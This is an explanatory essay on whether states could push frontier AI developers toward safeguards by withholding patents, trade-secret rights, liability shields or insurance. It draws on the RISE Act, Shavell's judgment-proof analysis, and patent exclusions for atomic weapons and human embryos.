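# Withholding Legal Protections from AI Developers That Lack Safeguards

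## What legal protections developers have and how a law could withhold them

A state can regulate companies by withholding certain legal protections from those that do not meet a condition, while leaving the activity itself lawful. Under such a law, an AI developer without specified safeguards could still train and sell a model but could not, for example, patent it, sue people who stole it, or rely on a cap on damages if it caused harm. The law would mainly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power they use or the money they spend.

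Suppose a legislature worries that frontier developers guard their model weights badly. (Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it.) The legislature could forbid a developer to train a frontier model until it has secured its computers against theft, or it could allow the training and fine any developer whose security falls short. It could instead deny patents, or a limit on liability, to developers with poor security. A careless developer breaks the law under either of the first two approaches, but under the third its poor security is legal and it loses whatever the withheld benefit was worth to it. The legislature can set the amount of a fine but not the value of a patent, which may be large to one firm and close to nothing to another.

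The closest proposal to a ban in current US politics would block the release of a model, not its training. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block the release of the most advanced models, and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text as of mid-September 2026. California, New York and Illinois have instead imposed duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Other bills would withhold a benefit, though those aimed at AI deal mainly with liability.

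### The protections

| Protection | What it does for a frontier developer | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Lets it stop others from using an invention, such as a training method, for about twenty years, in return for publishing how the invention works | A patent office, after examining an application |
| Trade secret | Lets it sue people who steal or leak valuable information, such as weights, if it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret | Nobody in advance; a court recognises the right when the owner sues |
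| Copyright | Lets it stop others from copying its code and, less certainly, its weights | The law itself, from the moment somebody writes the work |
| Trademark | Stops others from selling under its name | A trademark office and the courts |
| Contract enforcement | Makes customers, investors, staff and suppliers of computing power keep their promises or pay for breaking them | Courts |
| Bankruptcy protection | Holds off creditors while a failing company reorganises or sells what it owns | Courts, under a bankruptcy statute |
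| Liability shield | Blocks or caps lawsuits for harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for | A legislature |
| Insurance | Pays claims against the developer, up to a limit, in return for a premium | Private insurers |

Only some of these protections require an official's approval. Patent examiners already review every application and reject many, so they could consider one more ground for refusal as part of that review. Trade secrets need no such approval, so a law that denied them to unsafe developers would take effect years later, during a lawsuit. The person accused of stealing the secret would then have the most reason to prove that the developer lacked a safeguard.

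Developers also rely on patents to very different degrees. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, and that DeepSeek and xAI held no patents or applications anywhere. Google filed 671 in the United States that year, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). In *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, interprets OpenAI's small number as a sign that the company competes through secrecy and speed and uses patents as a supplement.

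Trade secret protection also has gaps. The law firm Foley & Lardner writes in *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) that trade secrets are often the most natural fit for proprietary training data, but it advises companies to add contracts and technical access controls because no one legal theory covers everything. *Open source and open access licensing* summarises a discussion in which panellists thought that model weights and outputs might not qualify for intellectual property protection at all, and that contract terms could provide some protection instead. So a frontier developer usually holds several overlapping claims to the same asset, and a law that removed one would leave it with the rest.

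### What a withholding law has to contain

Any such law must specify which developers or models it covers, what safeguards it requires, who decides whether a developer meets that requirement, and what happens if the developer doesn't. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, covers all four in a few pages. It would offer developers immunity from civil lawsuits over an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the product in serving a client.

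A developer is anyone who builds, controls or sells an AI product, with no threshold of computing power or cost. To qualify for protection, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and maintain them afterwards. These are a model card (a technical document covering training data, tests, limitations and risk mitigations) and a model specification (the instructions that set the product's intended behaviour, including prompts that users never see). The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures. It may redact trade secrets that are unrelated to safety if it gives a written reason for each redaction. No agency approves the documents or the redactions. If an injured client sued, a judge would examine the documents, and a developer that had not published them would have to defend the suit without the protection.

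Under the bill, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a material new failure. The penalty for missing the deadline is narrow, because the developer loses the immunity only where the lapse causes the harm. (The immunity never covers recklessness or wilful misconduct.) The bill's larger weakness is that it requires developers to describe their safeguards but not to have good ones, so a company with thin precautions and a thorough, honest model card would qualify. The mechanism is workable for a legislature worried about stolen weights, but immunity would need to depend on the quality of the safeguards.

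Defining whom a frontier AI law covers is harder. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that models change too fast for the law to regulate them individually. Developers adjust model weights almost weekly, and a fixed threshold soon covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Several thresholds drafted before "reasoning" models appeared would also have missed those models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run. Ball would instead regulate the firm, including its internal practices and every model it makes. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper likewise recommends that a frontier statute target large developers rather than models or uses, but not as the only way to regulate AI.

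The choice between covering firms and covering models is further complicated in a withholding law because legal protections attach to different things. A patent belongs to an invention and a trade secret to a piece of information, while bankruptcy concerns a whole company. If the law covered firms, a developer could lose its patents on chips or medical software because one model had poor safeguards. Covering models instead would require the law to say which patents go with which model, even though a dozen models may use the same training method.

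The choice of required safeguards can determine which developers are eligible for legal protection. Ball lists measures a frontier regime might encourage, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), monitoring for illicit requests, and government testing before release. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot meet some of these, because it usually cannot see how people use the model and cannot guarantee safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove, often at little cost. Requiring those measures would deny protection to nearly all open-weight developers, whatever else they did. A legislature may want that result, but it should choose it deliberately.

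### How the refusal happens

Some statutes deny a right automatically, without an official first having to make a finding about the particular developer's conduct. The US rule against patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons works this way. So does the RISE Act, since a developer that has published nothing has no immunity to claim. This approach is cheap to administer and needs no new agency, but it leaves developers unsure whether they are protected. A company that believes its security is adequate may not find out that a judge disagrees until several years and several models later, and a penalty that late and uncertain does little to change what the company builds now.

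Alternatively, somebody could determine beforehand whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Ball has proposed the most detailed version of this for AI. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that are independent of the industry and have the technical skill to write safety and security standards. Developers could opt in to certification by one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year. Certified developers would receive a safe harbour, meaning immunity from tort suits (claims for harm outside any contract) over other people's misuse of their models. The private body could revoke the safe harbour if the developer stopped complying, and the commission could revoke the private body's licence if it ignored violations. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would lose the protection even if they were certified.

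A developer under this arrangement knows its legal position before it releases anything. The drawback is that the arrangement depends on the certifiers. Ball wants several of them to compete, with developers choosing among them, so a certifier could win business by being lax. The commission's power to revoke licences is partly meant to prevent that. Senate negotiators face a similar question about who should judge safety. Stan describes the main fight over their bill as one about who runs the safety tests, with Senator Amy Klobuchar insisting that developers work with government experts.

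The RISE Act, Ball's scheme and an Illinois bill on frontier developers' liability all offer developers a protection they do not have today, so a developer that ignores the offer is no worse off than before. Taking away a right that a company already holds, such as trade secret protection for its weights, would leave it worse off, and it could argue in court that the state has seized its property. New benefits are legally easier to offer, but they come at someone else's expense. A liability shield, for example, deprives injured people of their claims. It also attracts developers only if they fear being sued without it. Ball thinks they should, because untrained juries would end up setting the first real safety standards and because plaintiffs go after whichever defendant has the most money. If that is wrong and courts turn out to be lenient, the shield is worth little, and the threat of withholding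 it would put little pressure on developers.

### Insurance

Private insurers, rather than legislatures, usually decide when to withhold insurance, and they do so to protect their own money. An insurer declines a customer, or writes an exclusion (a clause that removes some kind of loss from the policy), because it expects to lose money on the business or cannot work out what to charge.

Ball recalls an example from the United States in the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability set off a panic in the insurance market. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, as well as day-care providers and town governments, found cover unaffordable or could not get it at all, though no official had judged them unsafe. The federal government eventually created a separate compensation scheme for vaccines so that companies would keep making them. Private insurers can therefore put pressure on an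 industry by refusing cover, but they act on guesses about future claims, and their refusals can affect products the state wants more of.

A government can make insurance compulsory by forbidding the activity to anyone without cover. An insurer's refusal to cover a developer then has the force of a ban, and the insurer in effect sets the safeguards the developer must have.

### Where the idea comes from

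No single work established this idea. WillPearson (2024), in *Intellectual property of AI and existential risk in general?*, asked an online forum who was working on intellectual property law for technologies that could cause or prevent catastrophes, and nobody who replied could name a specific work. One short thread is weak evidence, but it fits the scattered state of the literature. One person who replied, who does AI risk work for clients, said they had several times seen intellectual property become a major issue in court when somebody tried to make a company reveal or reduce a risk.

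There are older precedents for withholding legal protections. European patent law bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality, and world trade rules allow other countries to do the same. Conditional limits on liability are also common. Since 1998, US copyright law has shielded online hosts from damages for infringing material their users upload, provided the hosts remove it when they learn of it.

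More recent proposals would govern AI through intellectual property. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) encouraged developers to write limits on harmful uses into the licences for their tools. *A Viral License for AI Safety* drew on the GNU General Public License, a software licence whose terms pass to any program that includes the licensed code. Because most AI research builds on existing code, the essay raised the possibility that a property such as "audited by an AI safety org" could spread the same way.

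In 2023, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a licensing scheme with a dedicated enforcer, called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, or CAITE. Schmit and Wagner explained it for general readers in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). Copyleft, the licensing method behind the GNU licence, lets anyone reuse a work on terms that also apply to whatever they make from it. Under CAITE, developers would release models and training datasets on copyleft terms with ethical conditions, such as disclosing the risks of an application, labelling deepfakes or reporting bias. Each developer would then transfer its power to enforce the licence to one quasi-governmental body. Schmit and Wagner compare this body to a patent troll, a firm that buys up patents in order to sue people, but call theirs a "troll for good". It could fine violators,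 issue warnings and recalls, and reward whistleblowers. As more developers joined, holdouts would lose access to a growing stock of shared material. Schmit and Wagner did not specify who would run the body or where it would sit.

CAITE depends on strong property rights, whereas withholding takes them away. Its conditions bind people because copying the model without a licence would be unlawful, which is a problem if weights turn out not to qualify for copyright. It also reaches only those who want the shared material, and a frontier developer that trains its own model on its own data may want little of it. Better AI has since weakened the licences further. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that a capable coding assistant can rewrite copyleft software into an equivalent program that anyone may release on any terms. A government also could not easily apply both approaches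 to one model. If it refused copyright to a developer that lacked safeguards, everyone else could copy that developer's work and ignore its licence conditions.

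## How much a lost protection must cost before a developer changes course

A developer has a financial reason to add a safeguard only if losing the protection would cost it more than the safeguard does. Call the yearly cost of the safeguard c. Let V1 be what the business earns in a year with the protection, and V0 what it earns with the best substitute. Let q be the chance that somebody notices the missing safeguard and the state then actually refuses the protection. A developer that cares only about money adopts the safeguard when

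c < q × (V1 − V0)

V0 is rarely zero because a developer can often find a substitute for the protection it loses. A company that cannot patent a training method can keep it secret, and one that cannot sue thieves can spend more on security. It then loses only the difference in value between the protection and the substitute. The refusal is also uncertain, since q is the chance that someone notices the developer lacks safeguards and that the protection is then refused. If the lack is noticed half the time, and refusal follows in half of those cases, q is only a quarter.

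A fine of F deters under nearly the same condition, c < q × F. The legislature can raise F if developers ignore it, whereas V1 − V0 shrinks whenever a developer finds a better substitute. But a fixed fine can lose its effect in a fast-growing industry. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A fine large enough to hurt the company in the first period would have had little effect in the second, while the value of a protection tends to grow with the business.

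### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that securing model weights against well-funded thieves costs a developer $200 million a year. Anthropic could afford that, but half a year of the safeguard would take about 6% of the $1.62 billion in adjusted operating income that Tully gives for the first half of 2026.

Suppose first that a developer without the safeguard loses its patents, which bring in $30 million a year more than secrecy would. (That figure may be too high for a company that files only a handful of patents.) Even with q at its maximum of 1, the developer would have to spend $200 million to save $30 million, so it skips the safeguard however much enforcement improves.

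Now suppose the protection is a liability shield, and without it the developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion judgment. The shield is worth 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year. The developer adopts the safeguard if q × $500 million is more than $200 million, so q must exceed 0.4. A $500 million yearly fine would have the same threshold.

But the value of the shield depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. If its managers put the chance of that judgment at 0.1% instead of 1%, they will value the shield at $50 million and skip the safeguard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the distortions to expect in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) A fine for the missing safeguard avoids this problem because managers who think a disaster is impossible can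 still expect an inspection.

A developer that loses the shield could buy insurance instead. If full cover were available for $300 million a year, losing the shield would cost the developer $300 million and the required q would rise to two-thirds. Cover on that scale may not exist. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That makes a shield harder to replace, but the developer may also be unable to pay for harms of that size itself.

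### Harms larger than the developer can pay for

A 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm has an expected cost to society of $10 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. If that $131 billion is all Anthropic has to lose, its own expected cost is at most 1% of it, or $1.31 billion a year. Legal protection from the judgment can't be worth more than that to the company, so the threat of withholding it can't justify spending more than that on safeguards, even where society would gain from spending several times as much.

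Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) formally analysed how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million, it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

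In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident causing harm H happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The socially best x minimises x + p(x)H. A risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than H minimises x + p(x)y instead. Each extra dollar of care reduces the firm's expected liability by less than it reduces expected harm, so the firm spends too little on care, and if y is low enough it spends nothing.

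How much care a firm takes also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that firms with limited assets take better care under negligence, because taking the required care removes their liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

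A shield with a safeguard condition works much like negligence. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve the 1% chance of the $1 trillion harm. Under strict liability with no shield, a developer with $131 billion would not buy the safeguard, because halving its expected liability of $1.31 billion would save it only about $655 million. If the safeguard also earned it a complete shield, the developer would save the full $1.31 billion, and would buy the safeguard as long as q exceeded about 0.76. That saving would be the same however little the safeguard reduced the risk. A legislature that attaches a shield to a useless precaution can therefore expect developers to adopt it, and injured people would lose their claims with no reduction in risk in return.

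Cash is a rough measure of what Anthropic could lose. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and its contracts for computing power at $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel. After a disaster, injured people would compete with those suppliers for the same money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company also raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Adding all of that to the $131 billion raises Anthropic's expected loss to about $2.1 billion a year, which is still only a fifth of society's expected loss.

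The owners could lose more than the cash. According to CBS News, the shares were briefly worth more than $2 trillion in total, twice the harm in the example. But a catastrophe would probably destroy much of that value whether or not a court awarded damages, because customers would leave and governments would step in. Losses that happen with or without the shield are not part of V1 − V0, so they may make the developer careful but they give the legislature no extra leverage.

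Most developers have far less to lose. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that at the end of June only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic. A developer with $2 billion would expect to lose $20 million a year from the same 1% risk, too little to justify even the $200 million safeguard. A large company can also reduce how much it stands to lose by putting the risky work in a thinly funded subsidiary.

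Evidence suggests that real firms behave as Shavell predicted. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of the effect, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies, and concludes from Boomhower that compulsory insurance can help. However, the economist Randolph Beard found that precautions are cheap for a nearly bankrupt firm, because the money it spends on them would otherwise have gone to its victims, so it might even buy too many. Trout explains that this matters less for rarer accidents, so it offers little comfort about catastrophes.

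Low assets and a low chance of getting caught (q) both weaken deterrence, and economists once used the terms for them interchangeably. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters to a legislature because the two problems need different remedies. If only a quarter of violators get caught, it can quadruple the fine to compensate, but that adds no deterrence when the developer already couldn't pay the original amount.

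A yearly fine or the loss of a patent affects a developer while it is still solvent, whereas the loss of a liability shield matters only once something has gone wrong. A company with $131 billion could pay a $5 billion yearly fine, and at a q of 1 that fine would justify almost four times as much spending on safeguards as the threat of the $1 trillion judgment.

Shavell considered other remedies, such as compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies, criminal penalties and direct safety rules, all of which have drawbacks. He later warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that financial requirements can shut out firms with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile. Direct rules can work even when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, because it must take the precaution before it can operate, but they depend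 on the regulator knowing what to require. A firm that follows them also doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of the risky activity.

### Delay

The calculations so far assume that every cost falls in the same year. In practice, the developer pays for a safeguard now and may lose the protection much later. A company that discounts future money by 10% a year values a dollar due in five years at about 62 cents today. If the $50 billion judgment would come five years after the developer skips the safeguard, the shield is worth $310 million instead of $500 million, and the required q rises from 0.4 to 0.64. At a discount rate of 20%, the shield is worth about $201 million and q has to be almost 1.

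High discount rates are plausible for frontier developers, who may expect the next few years to decide which of them survive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that thinks this way would give little weight to a lawsuit in 2031. Appeals can delay fines too, but an inspector who finds a missing safeguard can start the process without waiting for an accident or a theft.

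### Rivalry between developers

A safeguard can cost far more than its budget if it slows a developer down. Anthropic told investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). According to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), it also said that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Williams. A delay that lost 5% of sales in a quarter like that would cost $840 million in revenue, over four times the yearly budget of the safeguard in the example, although lower computing bills would offset part of the loss.

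A developer that delays a release to add a safeguard loses far fewer customers if its rivals have to accept the same delay. A uniform fine can come close to ensuring this if it is large enough to change every developer's behavior. Withholding legal protection does so less reliably, because the same protection is worth different amounts to different firms. Suppose one developer values the protection at $500 million a year and its rival, which has few assets to lose, values it at $20 million. The rival skips the safeguard and releases its models sooner. The first developer then loses customers in addition to paying for its own safeguard, and may drop it too.

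Trout argues that competition can also discourage safety research. This research is largely a fixed cost that a developer pays before it sells anything, and with more competitors, each firm has fewer sales from which to recover it. Rivals can use many of the results without paying. Each developer therefore has reason to do less research than would be best for all of them together, though insurers can sometimes correct this.

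### When refusal helps imitators

The rule predicts what the owner of a protection will do, but refusing the protection also changes what others are allowed to do. A fine goes to the treasury, whereas refusing a patent on a training method that the developer has already published lets rivals use the method for free. Much of the $30 million a year that the developer loses in the example may be royalties that those rivals no longer pay, and they can spend the savings on training more models. If their safeguards are no better than the developer's, the refusal spreads the dangerous activity while barely discouraging the developer.

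Stolen weights would be a worse case, because a developer with poor security is the most likely to lose its weights, and denying it the right to sue would make them safer to steal and more attractive to buy. The refusal may still be justified if the threat of it persuades enough developers to improve their security beforehand. That depends on the same c, q and V1 − V0, and the law makes matters worse for developers who are not persuaded. Refusing a liability shield has no comparable effect, because it benefits people the model injured, and their lawsuits add to the pressure on the developer.

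Judging whether a particular protection is worth withholding therefore requires answers to four questions:

1. How valuable is the protection to the developer, given its own view of the risks, how soon it would feel the loss and how much it has to lose?
2. How easily could the developer replace it with secrecy, private agreements, insurance or something else?
3. How reliably would an official or a court notice the missing safeguard and refuse the protection?
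4. Who gains from its absence: injured people, the public, or imitators who may be no safer?

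## Refusing patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention in enough detail for other specialists to make and use it. Taylor, in *Immoral Patents* (2021), stresses that a patent is only a right to exclude others. A company may sell a new drug once the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but not before, whether or not the company has a patent on the drug.

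A developer denied a patent because it lacked safeguards could likewise keep using its training method, losing only the chance of a monopoly on it.

American judges once refused patents on moral grounds without any instruction from Congress. In 1817 Justice Joseph Story told a jury that nobody could patent an invention "to poison people, or to promote debauchery, or to facilitate private assassination". Judges repeated Story's rule for almost 175 years, mainly in cases about gambling and deception. The Patent Office stopped applying it to gambling machines in 1977, and in 1999 the Federal Circuit, which hears all US patent appeals, abandoned it in a case about a product designed to fool customers. The Supreme Court had already declined in 1980 to consider the dangers of a genetically engineered bacterium when deciding whether it could be patented. Opponents of the patent warned of disease,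 pollution and a threat to the human race, but the justices said that they were not competent to weigh such risks and that Congress should do so.

US patent examiners can't currently refuse a patent on the grounds that the developer is reckless. Congress would have to write the safeguard condition into the statute. Taylor thinks Congress should decide such questions, because judges would rule only after companies had spent their research money, and investors couldn't predict the result. Judges also have no special expertise in moral questions and don't answer to voters.

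### Atomic weapons

Congress wrote its first exclusion of this kind into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The current version, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, forbids patents on any invention that is "useful solely" for using nuclear material or atomic energy in a weapon. It revokes earlier patents on such inventions and entitles their owners to "just compensation". Inventors can still patent something that has other uses, but the patent gives them no rights over its use in atomic weapons.

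The word "solely" makes the exclusion very narrow. In *In re Brueckner* (1980), the patent office had refused to patent a fuel pellet for laser fusion because people mainly used such pellets to develop weapons. Judge Miller reversed the refusal because the pellet also had a use outside weapons, and one such use was enough, whatever the pellet's main purpose. The Department of Energy had argued for the same reading.

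Inventors could also get around the exclusion by describing weapon parts in general terms. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes a 1967 patent on a pressure-sensitive switch for bombs of any sort. This was the switch that responded to altitude in the first atomic bombs. A 1976 patent covers a device for closing many electrical circuits at almost the same instant. The plutonium bomb used this device to fire its detonators.

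Almost every AI technique has harmless uses, so an exclusion for inventions useful only in dangerous AI would apply to almost nothing. A safeguard condition avoids this problem because the examiner would assess the developer's precautions rather than the invention's purpose.

The atomic exclusion is poor evidence on whether refusing patents discourages anyone. According to Taylor, the Senate committee behind the 1946 Act gave two reasons for it, neither of them moral. The government would have a monopoly on making atomic weapons, which left private patents with no role, and ordinary patent procedure risked disclosing secrets. The state was thus the only lawful buyer, and it wanted the research to continue. Congress created a board to compensate inventors in place of patents, and in the 1950s, Wellerstein reports, the inventors of the main plutonium processes received $100,000 each, though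 they would have earned more in a commercial market. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, sells to millions of customers, and nobody proposes to compensate it for a patent it loses through its own carelessness.

### Inventions that use human embryos

Europe's exclusion of inventions that use human embryos is a better test, since private companies did some of the embryo research, which remained legal in several countries. The EU's Biotech Directive of 1998 bars patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". The European Patent Office, which is not an EU body, adopted the same rule.

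The leading case concerned the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), which had applied for a patent on cultures of embryonic stem cells, cells that can develop into any tissue of the body. The office refused in 2004, and its highest appeal board upheld the refusal in November 2008. Although WARF had claimed only the cells, not the method of obtaining them, the board considered it sufficient that the only way to obtain them at the time of the application was to destroy an embryo. It made no difference that researchers could later get the same cells without destroying any more embryos.

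The second case took longer. Intellectual Property Watch's *EU High Court Bans Patents on Human Embryo Stem Cells for Research* (2011) traces it to a 1997 patent held by Oliver Brüstle, a German scientist who had made nerve cells from embryonic stem cells in the hope of treating Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and a German court revoked part of it in 2006. The court did so even though, as Bagley notes in *The New Invention Creation Activity Boundary in Patent Law* (2009), Brüstle's research was legal in Germany and the German government had paid for some of it.

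On appeal, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that an invention is unpatentable if it requires the destruction of an embryo. It defined embryos broadly enough to include unfertilised eggs that scientists had stimulated to divide. *Interfacing of Science, Medicine and Law* quotes the court's reason, that the written submissions described these eggs as capable of starting to develop as an embryo does. In December 2014 the court narrowed its definition. Such an egg now counts as an embryo only if it has the inherent capacity to develop into a human being, and national courts decide whether it does. The court changed its definition after little more than three years because it received better information about the biology. Definitions of adequate AI safeguards would probably need revision at least as often.

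Scientists expected the rulings to do a lot of damage. Callaway's *European Court Bans Patents Based on Embryonic Stem Cells* quotes Brüstle calling the 2011 decision "a disaster for Europe". Public funders, which don't need patents to recover their money, were disappointed but carried on. Tony Peatfield of Britain's Medical Research Council told the Science Media Centre that the council still expected to invest more than £130 million in stem cell and related research over four years.

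*The Ripple Effect of Intellectual Property Policy* (Bregman-Eschet, Bar-Ziv and colleagues, 2014), the best measurement of what happened, covers stem cell patent applications from 1990 to 2013 in Europe, in the United States (from 2001) and under the international filing system. Applications declined steadily after the European refusal of 2004. The decline was larger among private applicants than public ones, and it extended to non-embryonic stem cells. The study found no similar effect from changes in public funding.

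These figures are for patent applications, not experiments. An applicant who expects a refusal has little reason to apply, so filings would fall even if every laboratory kept working as before. That can't explain the whole decline, because filings also fell for cells that remained patentable. Bregman-Eschet and colleagues suggest that frequent policy changes made the whole field look risky to investors. But they also concede that the decline may reflect the many changes that came close together, not the 2004 decision alone.

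China's experience differed. Its 2006 examination guidelines ruled out patents on human embryonic stem cells and on ways of preparing them. Even so, according to *From strict moral standards to ethical neutrality*, applicants had filed 9,292 related patent applications there by June 2019, more than in any other country, and only 246 had succeeded. Some applicants may have hoped that the rules would change or that careful wording would get their applications through.

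Applicants in Europe also adapted. *Patenting embyronic stem cells*, a Belgian student's study, found that after the 2011 ruling examiners objected to any claim that implied destroying an embryo, so applicants rewrote many claims. Gènéthique's *Research into human embryo stem cells an off patent area for Europe* reports that companies delayed commercial therapies based on embryonic cells, and that the rulings steered researchers towards alternatives such as adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. Gènéthique welcomes this shift, and reprogrammed cells were also attractive for scientific reasons, so the rulings may explain only part of it.

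If the rulings redirected research, it was because scientists had a patentable alternative and private investors cared about patents. A safeguard condition would also give developers a patentable alternative, since they could qualify by adding the safeguard. It is much less certain that AI investors care enough about patents.

### Whether refusal is supposed to deter

Snow (2021), in *Moral Bars to Intellectual Property*, defends refusing patents and copyright to harmful creations but doesn't expect this to reduce their number. Intellectual property is usually justified as a way to encourage useful work, reward labour or respect the creator's autonomy, and Snow argues that none of these gives the state a reason to protect work that harms other people. He leaves control of the harm to criminal law, lawsuits and regulation. On this view, a legislature could be right to refuse patents to careless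 AI developers even if none of them changed their behaviour, but that won't satisfy a legislature that wants safer models.

Snow was responding in part to *The Upside of Intellectual Property's Downside* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2010), which recommends the opposite policy. Patents raise prices and keep out imitators, so the paper proposes granting them in industries that society would like to shrink. One of its examples is tax avoidance. Accountants devise new schemes for their clients whether or not they can patent them, so a patent mainly stops other accountants from copying the scheme.

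Snow accepts that granting protection might reduce the output of some harmful works. But he objects to rewarding the people responsible, and compares the idea to letting a few drug lords monopolise cocaine because they would charge more for it. He adds that the plan works only if owners sue imitators, and owners who never needed the protection may not bother.

Two of Snow's examples suggest that refusing a patent reduces an activity when the developer needs the patent to recover its costs. A drug company that can't recover its research costs without a patent will abandon a harmful drug if the state refuses to grant a patent. Someone who invents a cheap device for consuming nicotine will make it anyway, because being first to market is enough to repay the small cost. A frontier model costs vastly more than a nicotine device, but its developer can recover the money without a patent by keeping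 the weights on its own computers and charging people for access.

Patents can also give a cautious owner some control over what others do. Leo Szilard, who invented the nuclear reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his patent rights to influence how the US Army ran the atomic bomb project. According to Wellerstein, General Leslie Groves told him to sign over the rights or leave, and Szilard signed.

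Researchers have similarly argued over patents on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. In 2012 a British team called off a small outdoor test of a balloon and hose, partly because of concern about a patent application from two people connected with the project. Opponents of such patents fear that an owner seeking profit would press governments to use the technology, and might obstruct public research. The argument for patents is that an owner could deny licences to reckless users and that a patent makes the method public. Nobody has used the technology at scale, so neither side has much evidence. Governments would be the most likely customers, so the case is closer to atomic weapons than to commercial AI.

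### Refusing patents because of how the inventor behaved

The atomic and embryo exclusions apply to kinds of invention. A safeguard condition would instead depend on the developer's conduct, which patent offices have traditionally ignored. Bagley examines most closely whether they should consider it, starting with the murderer in Patrick Süskind's novel *Perfume*, who kills young women to extract their scent. The example raises the question of whether a patent office should consider how the inventor made the perfume if it is new and useful.

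Several countries take applicants' conduct into account, mostly to stop companies from taking plants and genes without permission. Since October 2009, China has refused patents on inventions that rely on genetic material obtained or used illegally. Applicants must also state where the material came from. Brazil can suspend or cancel the patent or take at least 20% of the gross income from the product. India can imprison offenders for up to five years. Norway requires applicants to disclose the source of biological material but punishes violations under its criminal code, without affecting the patent.

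Bagley sees a problem with cancelling a patent when the aim is to share its profits, since cancellation leaves less to share. Cancellation has a similar drawback for AI safety, because a developer that has permanently lost a patent gains nothing by fixing its security afterwards. Checking only at filing, as the European board did in the WARF case, would let a developer drop the safeguard the day after it applied and keep the patent for twenty years.

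A legislature could avoid both problems by suspending the developer's right to sue for infringement until the developer restored the safeguard. US law already separates owning a patent from enforcing it. Taylor gives the example of patents on surgical methods, which remain valid even though their owners can't collect damages from doctors who use the methods on patients. Courts also decline to enforce patents whose owners misled the patent office.

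Suspension would give accused infringers a reason to investigate the developer, since proof of a missing safeguard would defeat the lawsuit. They might find lapses that an examiner with no access to the developer's computers would miss. But they would look only if the developer sued them, so a developer that never enforces its patents would escape this scrutiny.

Lawmakers would also need to define how the misconduct must be connected to the invention. Bagley asks whether a researcher's speeding ticket on the way to the laboratory should count. Similarly, an AI developer with poor security around its weights might invent a better way to cool its data centres, though the poor security contributed nothing to the invention. China's rule deals with this by covering only inventions that depend on the illegal material. An AI statute could likewise cover only inventions that a developer made with,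 or for, a model without the required safeguards. The parties could still argue for years about which inventions it covered.

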